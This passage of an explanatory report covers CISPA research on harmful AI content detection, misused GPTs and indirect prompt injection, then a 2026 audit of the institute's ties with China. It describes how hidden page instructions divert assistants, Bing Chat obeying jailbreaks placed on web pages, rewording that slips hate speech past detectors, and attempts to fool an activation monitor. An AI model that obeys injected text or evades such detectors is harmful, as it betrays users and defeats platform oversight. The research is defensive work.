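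Both classifiers missed 58 of the same hateful pictures, including some that showed neo-Nazi tattoos. Cost was another obstacle. Checking 1,000 pictures with GPT-4V cost about $20 and took about 50 minutes, so a website with a million daily uploads would have paid $20,000 a day at that price.

Several classifiers trained on real photographs did worse on generated pictures. Stable Diffusion's filter, for example, scored 0.83 on real sexual pictures and 0.73 on generated ones. Generated pictures are more often in a painted style or arranged in a grid, and in a small experiment both features made the classifiers less accurate.

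Random noise changed almost none of the classifiers' answers, but the strongest adversarial examples fooled the five conventional classifiers nearly every time. These attacks require white-box access, but all five classifiers are open-source.

Qu and colleagues then trained their own classifier, PerspectiveVision, on the labelled pictures. Its average F1 score on five external datasets was 0.836, practically the same as GPT-4V's 0.830. Since PerspectiveVision is open-source, a platform can run it without paying OpenAI for every picture.

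### Hate speech written by chatbots

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about text in *HateBench*. They had six language models write about 34 groups of people, such as Christians, migrant workers and disabled people. Each model wrote both normally and with its safeguards bypassed. Of the 11,016 answers, 3,178 were refusals or otherwise unusable. The researchers labelled the other 7,838 by hand, found 3,641 of them hateful, and ran eight hate speech detectors on all 7,838.

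The best detector, TweetHate, had an F1 of 0.86, and OpenAI's moderation service had 0.85. Google's Perspective scored 0.82 overall, but its score fell from 0.88 on texts by GPT-3.5 to 0.62 on texts by the newer GPT-4. Shen and colleagues conclude that detectors work less well on text from newer models and need constant updating.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers collected | 1,836 | 1,836 |
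| Refusals and unusable answers | 335 | 789 |
| Hateful answers | 1,079 | 321 |
| Non-hateful answers that contained profanity | 17% | 53% |
| Non-hateful answers that Perspective classified correctly | 81.5% | 46.3% |

The detailed figures are less alarming. Perspective's score fell because it wrongly flagged harmless texts, many of which contained swear words used for emphasis. Its F1 score and its accuracy on harmless texts imply that it still caught about 98% of GPT-4's hateful answers. GPT-4 also wrote hateful text in 17% of its answers, compared with 59% for GPT-3.5. TweetHate's score hardly changed between the two models.

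False alarms still do harm when they lead a platform to remove a post that praises a group in coarse language. Perspective also performed unevenly across groups. On machine-written texts, its F1 score was 0.93 for texts about Christians and 0.67 for texts about gay people.

These tests assumed that nobody was trying to avoid detection. The team then took 120 hateful texts that three leading detectors had all caught and slightly altered their wording, using known methods that need only black-box access. The most effective method got 97% of them past the detectors on average. It needed hundreds of queries per text, which a platform might notice. An attacker who first trained a copy of the detector, a form of model stealing, could work 13 to 21 times faster and send the platform fewer queries. A detector that scores well on ordinary texts therefore offers little protection against an organised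 campaign.

The group has also measured how prompts meant to defeat chatbot safeguards spread online.

### Misused chatbots in OpenAI's store

In November 2023, OpenAI began letting users build their own versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs. A builder writes instructions, can add files and outside services, and can offer the result in the GPT Store. In *GPTracker* (2025), Shen, Shen and colleagues looked for GPTs that openly broke OpenAI's rules. Three of the authors were at CISPA and one was at Flexera.

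The store's home page shows only about 200 GPTs, so the team searched the store for each of the 10,000 most common English words every two weeks from March to October 2024. They found 755,297 GPTs. A language model read each GPT's name, description and suggested opening questions and gave it a risk score for each kind of forbidden use. Two authors then reviewed the 3,166 GPTs with high scores and kept only those both considered misuse.

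That left 2,051 GPTs from 1,634 builders, or about one in 370. The largest categories were illegal activity (710), fraud (544) and economic harm (338). These GPTs violated OpenAI's policy, but the violations vary greatly in seriousness. "Economic harm" includes sports betting, and "fraud" includes many GPTs that reword machine-written text to evade detectors. One builder published 97 of these rewording GPTs in four hours. Another rewording GPT had about 300,000 conversations, roughly 40% of the total for all 2,051.

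The team also sent the suggested opening questions to 1,314 of the GPTs. GPTs in the illegal activity category answered 77% of the time when they used no extra tools, and 100% of the time when they called an outside service. But the 100% figure is based on very few cases, because only 49 conversations in the whole study used outside services alone. The team compared a misused GPT with ordinary ChatGPT in only one example, where ordinary ChatGPT refused to answer. The answer rates therefore don't show how much the builders' changes weakened the safeguards.

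The true number of misused GPTs is probably higher, since the search could find only those whose descriptions revealed the misuse. A separate check of the web addresses in builders' profiles found 50 malicious sites linked to 446 GPTs. Many of these GPTs looked like ordinary coding or trading assistants, and the victims in such cases are the users themselves. GPTs linked to one suspected malware site had passed OpenAI's review and had about 139,000 conversations.

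### The newer models

None of these percentages measures how often a current system produces harmful material. The four generators in *Unsafe Diffusion* date from 2021 and 2022, GPT-4 is several generations old, and the GPT Store data end in October 2024.

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) examines safety risks in more recent image generators. If better understanding of prompts makes a model more dangerous, as the 2023 comparison suggested, then today's generators depend much more on their safeguards than older ones did. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) examines stories that a user builds over several pictures. A filter that checks one picture at a time, like those in *UnsafeBench*, can't recognise hate that appears only when someone reads the pictures together.

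Researchers would have to give old and new models the same prompts and label the results by the same rules to show whether generators have become safer since 2023. They would also need a new classifier, or at least new hand labels, because a classifier trained on images from 2022 may misjudge images from 2026.

### Reporting, labelling and publishing

Shen and colleagues reported 1,804 misused GPTs to OpenAI on 11 September 2024, and 1,316 of them (73%) were gone two weeks later. They reported another 247 in November. Five builders put up new misused GPTs after losing old ones, one of them under almost the same name. Reporting worked fairly well here because OpenAI runs the store and can delete GPTs from it, whereas nobody can recall a copy of Stable Diffusion that a user has downloaded.

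In all four studies, the authors labelled the material themselves. Qu and colleagues didn't want to expose paid online workers to the pictures, and untrained workers might not have recognised coded hate symbols. Their ethics board approved the plan on the condition that the pictures contained nothing illegal to view or own. Labelling by the authors still exposes a few researchers to thousands of disturbing pictures. Because the same people wrote and applied the definitions, any blind spot in the definitions will probably recur in the labels.

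The researchers limited what they published. *Unsafe Diffusion* withholds its list of keywords, and *UnsafeBench* offers its pictures only on request and for research. *GPTracker* shortens the names of GPTs and builders. But *Unsafe Diffusion* explains how the team made the memes, because Qu and colleagues thought warning developers mattered more than keeping the method secret.

That decision seems defensible, since the editing methods were already public and an abuser would have learned little from the paper. The labelled pictures are more sensitive because they can be used to train not only a filter but also a generator that makes similar ones. Restricting access reduces that risk but makes it harder for outsiders to check the labels that the percentages depend on.

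## What happens when a language model reads text written by an attacker?

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads on a user's behalf, such as a web page or an e-mail, and the model follows them. The user is the victim, unlike in ordinary chatbot misuse, where the user types the harmful request. The attacker doesn't need an account with the model's operator or, unlike someone who poisons training data, any influence over the model's training.

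Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise a museum's web page about an exhibition of clocks. The page also contains an instruction, in white letters on a white background, for any AI that reads it to reply with a pancake recipe instead. The user can't see the instruction, but the assistant receives it with the rest of the text and may follow it.

### One stream of text

When a user asks a language model to summarize a museum's page about clocks, the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the page as a single sequence of tokens, and it predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can put markers around each part and train the model to follow them, but the markers are only more tokens in the sequence. The page has to influence the answer for the model to summarize it, and nothing in the calculation limits that influence to supplying facts about clocks.

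Older software had a similar flaw, which engineers learned to fix. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a website, and the database runs them. The fix is to send the command and the user's entry to the database separately, so that it never treats the entry as a command. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, a technical director there, argues that language models may never get an equally complete fix, because they only predict the next token.

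### The first demonstrations

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks on a language model by someone other than the person typing the prompts. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the two were the same person. Three of the six authors, Sahar Abdelnabi, Thorsten Holz and Mario Fritz, were at CISPA, and the others were at Saarland University and the company sequire technology.

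The team assumed that the attacker had no access to the victim's conversation and could only place text where the language model was likely to find it, such as on a public web page, in a code repository, in an e-mail to the victim, or in a passage that the victim copies into a chatbot. They sorted the possible harms into six classes.

| Class of harm | Example |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | The assistant coaxes personal details out of the user and passes them on |
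| Fraud | The answer directs the user to a fake prize or login page |
| Malware | The assistant recommends a harmful link, or mails the injected text to the user's contacts |
| Intrusion | The assistant fetches new instructions from the attacker's server, or saves the old ones in its memory for later sessions |
| Manipulated content | The summary is wrong or one-sided, or leaves out certain sources |
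| Availability | The assistant becomes slow or useless |

Greshake's team tested attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, the programming assistant GitHub Copilot and mock applications it had built on OpenAI's models. The mock applications could search, read and send e-mail, and store notes, but only with prepared content. For Bing Chat, the researchers put the hidden text in pages on their own computers, so no other users came across it.

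Bing Chat usually kept following the injected instructions for the rest of the conversation. It ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak, a prompt meant to defeat a model's safeguards, but it accepted the same kind of prompt from a web page. The attacker often only had to state a goal, such as persuading the user to open a link, and the model wrote the persuasive text. The attack on Copilot was less reliable and worked much less well inside larger programs.

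These are demonstrations on a few systems from early 2023. They establish that the attacks were possible but give no success rates.

### Measuring the missing boundary

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a numerical measure of how well a model keeps instructions and data apart, so that researchers could compare models. Fritz was the paper's CISPA author. Abdelnabi had moved to Microsoft, and the other three were at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria.

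They treat a model *g* as a function with two inputs, an instruction *s* and data *d*. They then add a short extra request *x*, the probe, either to the data or to the instruction, and compare the answers:

sep(*g*) = E[ *D*( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

*D* measures how much the two distributions of possible answers differ, and E is the average over many examples. A model that joins its two inputs into one text gives the same answers in both cases and scores 0. A model that never carries out requests in the data would answer the probe in only one case, so its score would be high.

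Nobody can calculate *D* over every possible answer, so the team looked for a word that shows whether the model answered the probe. In one example, the model has to judge the sentiment of a sentence about a failed product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The word "murder" will almost certainly appear only if the model answers the probe. The practical score counts only the cases where the word appears when the probe is in the instruction. It is the share of those cases in which the word does not appear when the probe is in the data.

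The team tested nine models on 9,160 such examples. They tried three ways to improve separation: choosing the best of several prompt wordings, having a computer search for helpful tokens, and fine-tuning. The computer search helped little. "Utility" in the table is the share of probes the model answered, as it should, when they were in the instruction.

| Model | Separation, untreated | Separation, best wording | Separation, fine-tuned | Utility, untreated | Utility, fine-tuned |
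|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% | 95.3% | – | 83.3% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% | 89.5% | – | 79.2% | – |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2% | 92.4% | 95.0% | 36.7% | 30.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 56.9% | 56.9% | 96.4% | 46.7% | 64.7% |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3% | 30.8% | 97.0% | 84.8% | 69.2% |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8% | 49.8% | 98.4% | 86.0% | 51.6% |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 44.3% | 62.6% | 93.3% | 83.3% | 16.5% |
| Starling (7B) | 14.0% | 39.5% | 95.5% | 86.9% | 77.4% |
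| Zephyr (7B) | 30.0% | 36.3% | 96.1% | 50.4% | 40.7% |

Without any mitigation, GPT-4 answered about 7,600 probes when they were in the instruction, and it also answered about 6,000 of those when they were in the data. Better wording cut the 6,000 to roughly 420. However, GPT-4 had helped write the test examples, which may have given it an advantage.

More capable models were often worse at separating instructions from data. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5, and Llama-3 did worse than Llama-2. Zverev and colleagues suspect that weaker models struggle to do two tasks at once and so ignore the one in the data, while stronger models do both. They concluded that larger models alone were unlikely to solve the problem.

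Fine-tuning raised separation to more than 93% in every model that the team could fine-tune, but average utility fell from 68% to 50%. After fine-tuning, Llama-2 answered only one in six of the probes it was supposed to answer. Utility here measures only whether the model answers these probes, which are short additional questions, so a model that ignores them may still do its main task well.

The probes are also harmless, so the score measures confusion between instructions and data more than resistance to a determined attacker. This confusion can cause trouble even without an attacker. In the paper's opening example, a colleague's e-mail asks the recipient to send a confirmation, and an assistant that was only supposed to summarise the e-mail sends one.

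Zverev and colleagues called for new model designs because prompts and fine-tuning both had drawbacks. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that gives a token a different embedding depending on whether it belongs to the instruction or the data.

### Detecting a change of task

Another defence leaves the model as it is and checks for signs that its task has changed. *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) calls such a change "task drift". Fritz was again the CISPA author, and the other five were at Microsoft, including Ahmed Salem, who had worked on backdoors and model hijacking at CISPA.

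The method uses activations, the intermediate numbers that a neural network computes at each of its layers. The operator first runs the user's request through the model alone and records the activations at the last token. The operator then runs the request together with the retrieved text, records the activations again and subtracts:

Δ = *a*(request + text) − *a*(request)

A page about clocks that also contains a new task changes the activations differently from a page that is only about clocks, and a simple classifier learns to tell the two kinds of Δ apart. In most of the experiments, the operator wraps both inputs in a prompt asking the model to list the requests it is about to carry out. The operator reads the activations before the model writes anything, because the list it writes is often vague or wrong.

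Abdelnabi's team trained the classifier on Wikipedia paragraphs, some of which contained planted ordinary tasks such as trivia questions. The training data contained no attacks, but the test data included malicious requests and jailbreaks. The best version separated texts containing an injected task from clean ones with an AUC of at least 0.99 on each of six models, which ranged from 3.8 to 70 billion parameters.

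The researchers also used a harder collection of about 13,000 examples, with very long documents, several languages, computer code and subtle wording. The table compares the method's results on one of the six models with those of detectors from two commercial developers.

| Detector | AUC, main test | AUC, harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Activation method | 0.996 | 0.934 |
| Activation method, retrained on similar examples | – | 0.989 |
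| Prompt Shields (Microsoft) | 0.988 | 0.959 |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 0.974 | 0.728 |

If the scores of clean and injected texts followed two equally wide bell curves, a detector with an AUC of 0.934 would catch about 42% of injections at a false positive rate of 1%, and one with an AUC of 0.989 would catch about 82%. If an assistant read 10,000 documents, ten of which contained an injection, the retrained detector would catch eight of the ten at those rates and also stop about 100 harmless documents.

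The method seems to detect more than the presence of a question. In one experiment, the clean texts contained remarks such as "you may be wondering" followed by a question and its answer, while the injected texts contained direct requests for the model to answer the same questions. The classifier separated the two with an AUC of up to 0.997 when using the later layers.

An attacker who knows about the defence could try to keep Δ small. The team tried presenting the injected task as a step in the user's own task, and asking the model to lie about it. The injected texts still looked different from clean ones. But two hand-written tricks are a mild test, and long injections left a weaker trace in some models. The team also couldn't explain exactly what the activations capture, which makes it hard to predict what would defeat the method. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) later published *LLMail-Inject*,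 a dataset from a public competition that invited attacks on several defences, including this one.

Only someone with white-box access can read activations, so a model's developer can use this defence, but a company that rents the model through an ordinary interface can't.

### Limiting what an assistant can do

David C warns against filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can keep rephrasing. He recommends assuming that some injections will succeed and using ordinary software to restrict what the system can do afterwards.

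He cites one simple rule, under which a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. An assistant reading the museum's page could then write a summary but could not open the user's mail or files. The hidden line might still make it produce a pancake recipe, but a line asking for the user's mail would fail however the attacker worded it.

The rule prevents much of what people want from an assistant. Suppose a user asks it to read a plumber's e-mail, find a free afternoon in the calendar and reply. The plumber is an outsider, so the assistant would lose access to the calendar and the outgoing mail as soon as it read the message. The user could approve each step instead, but that takes time, and people tend to stop reading the steps when they have to approve dozens of them. The rule's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents",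 according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

Restrictions also have to cover actions that look harmless. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an assistant can leak a secret just by opening a web address that contains it. Restrictions don't help when the attacker wants to change the model's answer. In an example from David C, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's model to approve it. The model needs no special privileges to give a bad candidate a good score, so someone still has to read the CV.

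### Agents with access to mail, files and code in 2026

An agent uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a mail program. Agents are more exposed than the chatbots of 2023. Anthropic points out that any page, advertisement or embedded document could carry an injection, and that a browser agent can fill in forms and download files.

Results in developers' own safety documents show that they have made agents much harder to divert. The technology news site VentureBeat reported the results for Claude Opus 4.6, The Decoder reported those for Opus 5 in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and TechRepublic reported those for GPT-5.6 Sol in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

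| Model, 2026 | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Restricted programming environment | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Operating a computer screen, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | The same, up to 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Security firm Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
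| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Instructions hidden in material such as e-mails, files and code | 3.77% |

The Opus 4.6 results show why a single attempt is a poor test. An attacker can send 200 e-mails with little more effort than one. Opus 5 had no failures in the 129 scenarios, which is impressive, but even if those were a random sample of real ones, its true failure rate could be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. Attackers don't choose scenarios at random, so the rate in real attacks could be higher.

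Some of the progress comes from safeguards around the model. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external test of indirect injection.

In OpenAI's tests, indirect attacks were much harder to stop than attacks that came directly from the user, only about 0.05% of which succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic notes that this figure is the share of attempts that succeeded in the tests, not the probability of a real breach. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

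Customers can't easily use such figures to choose between companies. A VentureBeat comparison from spring 2026 found that Anthropic had published injection tests for tool use, programming, computer use and browsing. OpenAI had published a single score for connections to outside services, and Google had published nothing on injection for Gemini 3.

Security agencies remain much more cautious about agents than one might expect from the developers' figures. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand, advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Under that advice, a hospital could let an agent sort catering orders but not patients'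 e-mails.

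## What did the 2026 investigation of CISPA's ties with China find?

External auditors reported in September 2026 that CISPA had protected its research so poorly that sensitive findings could have leaked to China at any time. They could not tell whether any had leaked. Their report is confidential, so most of what outsiders know comes from what Dorothee Bär, the federal research minister, told a parliamentary committee.

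The case is about research security, which means protecting research from unwanted transfer of knowledge and from foreign interference. Knowledge can leak through spies with stolen passwords, but also through a guest researcher with a legal account or a joint project whose foreign partner turns out to work for an army.

The German Science Council, which advises the federal and state governments, published recommendations on the subject in May 2025. They treat the unwanted outflow of knowledge separately from security-relevant research, according to the federal government's reply to an inquiry by the Left party, *Maßnahmen zur Forschungssicherheit und zum Aufbau einer nationalen Plattform für Forschungssicherheit* (2025). Both concerns applied at CISPA, because many of its researchers study how to attack computers.

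### From the first warnings to the audit

The first known warning dates from 2023. According to Asar and other Green members of parliament, the research ministry's answer to a parliamentary question suggests that security agencies told the ministry that year about continuing concerns over CISPA. The ministry then reportedly demanded a research security strategy. CISPA first presented one at a supervisory board meeting on 10 June 2026. The ministry wanted CISPA to apply the strategy at once and bring a timetable to the next meeting.

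About three years is a long time to wait for a strategy. If this account is right, the ministry shares the blame, because it knew about the concerns and its government provided most of the center's funding. The Greens asked what the ministry had done in the meantime.

On 18 June, eight days after the board meeting, the business newspaper Handelsblatt alleged that CISPA had worked with Chinese scientists linked to military circles and with universities that may be on US sanctions lists, according to osna.fm's *German Research Ministry Demands Investigation into Cispa's Alleged Ties to China*. Sensitive data and know-how about AI and cybersecurity might have reached China as a result. The research ministry promised a quick and thorough review.

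A US listing doesn't by itself forbid a German institute to write a paper with the listed university, but it is a good reason to check the university first. German research organisations can use a public database from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which rates Chinese universities by their links to the military. Asar and colleagues wanted to know what other tools these organisations use.

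They also asked whether money from Chinese state programmes had reached CISPA since 2019, and on what conditions. The acknowledgements in a joint paper aren't enough to establish this, because they usually list every author's funders. A Chinese programme named there may have funded only the Chinese partner.

On 22 June, CISPA's two shareholders, the federal government and the Saarland, decided to commission an external review. They also released Michael Backes from his operational duties as scientific director until the review was complete (CISPA, *Shareholders decide on independent review of the allegations raised in the press*, 2026). The stated reason for releasing him was to rule out any appearance of a conflict of interest. He kept his title, and the shareholders could reverse the decision at any time. CISPA said he supported the decision and welcomed the review.

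A forensic team from the accounting firm KPMG was assigned to find out to what extent information had flowed from CISPA to China, according to a notice from the German parliament (Bundestag), *Sonderprüfung zu Vorgängen am CISPA Helmholtz-Zentrum* (2026). Such teams usually reconstruct events in an organisation from contracts, e-mails and computer records.

Asar and colleagues asked whether KPMG would also examine how the ministry had carried out its duties on the supervisory board. The question was fair because the owners had commissioned the audit and one of them had apparently known of the concerns since 2023. In mid-September the government declined to give details about a possible leak while the audit was running, according to the Bundestag's *Kein neuer Stand zum möglichen Wissensabfluss im Fall CISPA* (2026).

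The audit, which produced a 400-page report, took three months and cost the federal government about 1.7 million euros, as *Bund zahlt 1,7 Millionen Euro für Cispa-Sonderprüfung* reported in November. That is likely more than a new group leader's three research posts cost over five years.

### What the auditors found and what they could not confirm

Bär briefed parliament's research committee on 23 September, a day after the report was ready. She said the full version had to be classified as "VS-Vertraulich", the second-lowest of Germany's four secrecy levels. The table compares the allegations with the findings that became public, mainly through *Prüfbericht wirft IT-Forschungszentrum Cispa Mängel vor* (Löw, 2026).

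| Subject | Allegation | Auditors' finding |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | CISPA worked with scientists linked to the Chinese military and with universities that may be on US sanctions lists | CISPA cooperated and published with "risk-laden" people and institutions from China |
| Protection | Security agencies had unresolved concerns | CISPA protected data and trade secrets inadequately, and the ways into its research network made a leak possible at any time |
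| Leak | Sensitive data and know-how may have reached China | Neither confirmed nor ruled out |

"Risk-laden" is a weaker description than "linked to the military". The public accounts don't specify which partners the auditors meant or how they judged the risk, so outsiders can't tell how much of the Handelsblatt report the auditors confirmed.

The finding about protection is much clearer. CISPA's organisation and technical measures were "in no way" good enough to keep trade secrets from being passed abroad without permission, according to a passage from the journalist Jan-Martin Wiarda that *CISPA entfacht Debatte über Forschungssicherheit* (Henschel, Soldato and Dreyer, 2026) reprints. Bär said that, figuratively speaking, the center's doors and gates had stood wide open. The auditors also criticised the center's leadership.

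German law treats information as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. If CISPA did not take such steps, it might have trouble suing anyone who took its unpublished work.

The auditors said that the data available at CISPA was not enough to say firmly whether there had been a leak. They may have lacked records of who had opened or copied which files, although the public accounts don't specify what was missing. To prove in 2026 that someone copied a folder from the research network in 2024, for example, an investigator would need a record of who opened the folder and where the copy went. In August, Rupp, Jünger and colleagues (2026), members of the far-right AfD party, had asked in *Forschungssicherheit in der Helmholtz-Gemeinschaft* how CISPA logged access to its research data and source code, and whether it could detect mass downloads.

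When an audit relies on poor records, finding no leak is only weak evidence that none occurred. If CISPA's records would have revealed only one leak in ten, the auditors had a 90% chance of finding nothing if there was a leak and a 100% chance if there was none. In that case, someone who thought a leak was 30% likely before the audit should still think it about 28% likely afterwards.

Both sides in the political argument have therefore read too much into the result. Wiarda correctly stresses that months of investigation produced no proof of the central suspicion, but the investigators may have had little chance of finding any. The weak security Bär points to makes a leak more plausible than at a well-protected institute, but it doesn't prove that one happened.

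Handelsblatt also counted how many members of two research groups were of Chinese origin, and two parliamentary inquiries repeated the figures as premises for their questions. The figures are not evidence of what anyone did. The public findings concern access, organisation and partner institutions. An institute can fix problems in these areas by limiting who may open sensitive files and logging access, under the same rules for every employee.

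### Why attack research was at issue

Marc Henrichmann, a Christian Democrat who chairs the parliamentary committee that oversees Germany's intelligence services, was worried about CISPA's findings on software vulnerabilities, attacks on AI systems and disinformation. He told Handelsblatt that if researchers connected to the Chinese military apparatus had a part in such work at a state-funded center, it was a security matter of the highest priority, according to osna.fm's *German Politicians Worry Over CISPA's China Ties Amid Security Concerns*.

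Attack research is clearly dual-use, meaning the same knowledge has both civilian and military uses. A method for planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off, helps a hospital test a model before buying it. It could also help an intelligence service tamper with a model that a foreign army will use. Researchers can't remove the military use and keep the civilian one, because a defender has to know how the attack works.

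Most of CISPA's published attacks on machine learning would need more work before they could be used that way, because its researchers usually test them on public image datasets. Research on flaws in real devices is more directly useful to an attacker.

Asar and colleagues asked whether anyone had reviewed sensitive papers written with Chinese institutions before publication, where sanctions or export controls might apply. Their examples were papers on manipulating AI models, on backdoors and on weaknesses in firmware, the software built into a device. They asked specifically for documented reviews under German foreign trade law and the EU's Dual-Use Regulation. The AfD members asked how many such reviews CISPA had carried out since it was founded.

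These rules require a licence to export certain listed goods, software and technical knowledge from the EU. E-mailing a controlled design to a colleague in another country can count as an export. Exemptions for basic scientific research and information that is already public cover many university papers. But a working attack on a commercial product is hard to describe as basic research, and a draft that two teams are still writing isn't public yet. A center that publishes hundreds of papers on attacks would therefore need someone to check the doubtful ones and record the reason for each decision.

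Without a record of the reviews, neither the center nor its owners could show that anyone had considered whether the papers were legal. A missing record wouldn't mean that a paper was illegal, and most of the papers might have passed review without difficulty.

Raphael Schäfer, a Christian Democrat in the Saarland's parliament, called for special security standards for research on cybersecurity, AI and dual-use technology, according to osna.fm's *Security Scrutiny*. He also had questions about the state government's role in overseeing the center.

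### Can openly published research leak?

After leaving CISPA, Backes wrote on LinkedIn that the primary goal of science is to exchange information within collaborations that scientists have deliberately entered. He regards such exchange as neither a mistake nor a breach of the rules. Bär, by contrast, concludes from the case that German science urgently needs professional research security, above all for dual-use technologies.

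Backes has a strong argument about published papers. Most of what CISPA's researchers publish is free to read online, so a Chinese army engineer can learn how a published backdoor works without a co-author in Saarbrücken. If a method is too dangerous to share with a particular partner, it is also too dangerous to publish, because the partner can download the paper like anyone else. An export review that looked only at who wrote a paper would therefore miss the main problem.

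But research centers also have a great deal of unpublished material, which Rupp and colleagues say includes source code, trained models, training data, security analyses and research results. Withholding sensitive material, as CISPA's researchers did in their studies of harmful pictures, does little good if someone can get into the network where the originals are stored. The center may also hold confidential material from partner companies that never agreed to share it with a third party.

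Early access to research also helps an attacker less with most attacks on machine learning models than with flaws in phones. A researcher who discovers a flaw in a phone usually tells the manufacturer first and waits for a repair before publishing, and the flaw is far more useful to an attacker during those weeks or months than afterwards. Researchers often post papers on machine learning attacks online months before the conference, and many of the weaknesses have no quick repair, so an attacker who reads the paper later loses little.

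Skills are the hardest kind of knowledge to protect. Papers seldom describe the attacks that failed, so someone who has spent four years building attacks knows things that a reader doesn't. A center can't stop people from taking their skills elsewhere without giving up part of its purpose, because it trains doctoral students, and most of them eventually leave for other jobs. It can set tighter limits on who takes part in certain projects, but a ban on taking skills abroad would end most international research.

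Backes's argument therefore covers only published results and whatever partners have knowingly agreed to share, and does not answer the auditors' main criticism. The purpose of scientific cooperation is not to give outsiders access to the whole research network, and a center that studies information security should have known how to cooperate without giving such access.

The ministry's general point about dual-use research is sound, but the public findings don't identify any joint paper that did harm or that CISPA should not have published. The audit supports better protection of the network and unfinished work much more than it supports restricting joint publications in general.

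Alicia Hennig, a China specialist whom the Institute for Security and Development Policy in Stockholm interviewed for *What Does the CISPA Case Tell Us About Research Security* (2026), thinks the problem extends well beyond one center. Henschel and colleagues quote her describing some inertia in dealing with such risks, especially in academia, where the ideal of open science still prevails. In July, Handelsblatt had reported on sensitive contacts between other leading German researchers and China.

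### New powers for the owners

On 24 September, the day after Bär's briefing, Rhein-Zeitung reported that Backes was leaving the center he had founded. The owners had already changed how they controlled it.

Under the old arrangement, the managing directors ran the company on their own responsibility. According to CISPA, the supervisory board checked whether their decisions were lawful, sensible and economical. German law didn't require such a board. The owners had created it through the company's articles, which presumably made it easier for them to reduce its rights.

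They did so weeks before KPMG finished. Wiarda (2026) reported in *Wiarda-Newsletter (35/26)* that documents show the federal government and the Saarland widened their own powers during the audit. Two members of the board resigned in protest. One of them, Siegfried Dais, a former senior manager at the engineering company Bosch, called the owners' treatment of Backes "probably not in accordance with the rule of law".

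The board had eight members when it elected Karl-Eugen Huthmacher as its chairman in November 2025, according to Michely (2025), in *Karl-Eugen Huthmacher elected Chairman of the CISPA Supervisory Board*. If it still had eight members before the departures, it lost a quarter of them. Huthmacher was once state secretary at the federal research ministry, the same ministry that cut the board's rights.

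The ministry explained its reasons in more detail in October, but Wiarda (2026), in *Wiarda-Newsletter (37/26)*, found that the explanation left questions open and contained contradictions. The timing is awkward because the owners changed the rules before the audit ended, so they can't justify the change by its results. They could argue that the years without a security strategy were reason enough, since the old board had supervised the center during that time. But that argument also counts against the ministry, which had a seat on the board. Bär has since announced that her ministry will once again fill that seat itself.

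Markus Weißkopf of the trade newsletter Research.Table says power is moving from CISPA's management to its shareholders, and so to politicians. This may speed up security reforms, but it also risks letting officials influence which subjects the center studies and whom it works with, which a research institute normally decides for itself.

It is unclear who will replace Backes as scientific director. The other managing director, Kevin Streit, was responsible for administration. An organisation chart that CISPA (2026) issued in August still showed Backes at the top, six weeks after he stopped working there day to day. A successor would have less freedom than he had and would need to build up security procedures while persuading good researchers to stay. Both owners would be watching closely.

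### The ten-point plan and the China cooperations

The argument soon spread to the rest of German science. In early October, a ten-point plan for research security began to circulate. It came from the parliamentary group of the Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party, to which Bär belongs. Wiarda called it an attack on the autonomy of research institutions and said it contradicted the Science Council's recommendations. The plan was unpublished, so his readers could not check his judgement against the text.

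The Social Democrats, who govern with the Christian Democrats, responded with their own paper. They also want more binding rules and a larger role for the security agencies, but they set firmer limits on state intervention and prefer to decide case by case, according to the risk. In mid-October the two parties still had to agree on a common position.

For CISPA, the Social Democrats' approach would fit the auditors' findings better, at least as Wiarda describes the two papers. A risk-based rule could require a review for a joint project on weaknesses in phones but not for one on detecting generated pictures. Applying it would take people who can tell such projects apart, because a government official without a background in machine learning might stop a harmless paper over the word "attack" in its title, or overlook a more worrying one with a dull title.

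Some of that expertise may come from the new National Platform for Research Security. Its steering committee was due to meet for the first time in October, and its service unit is meant to advise research institutions.

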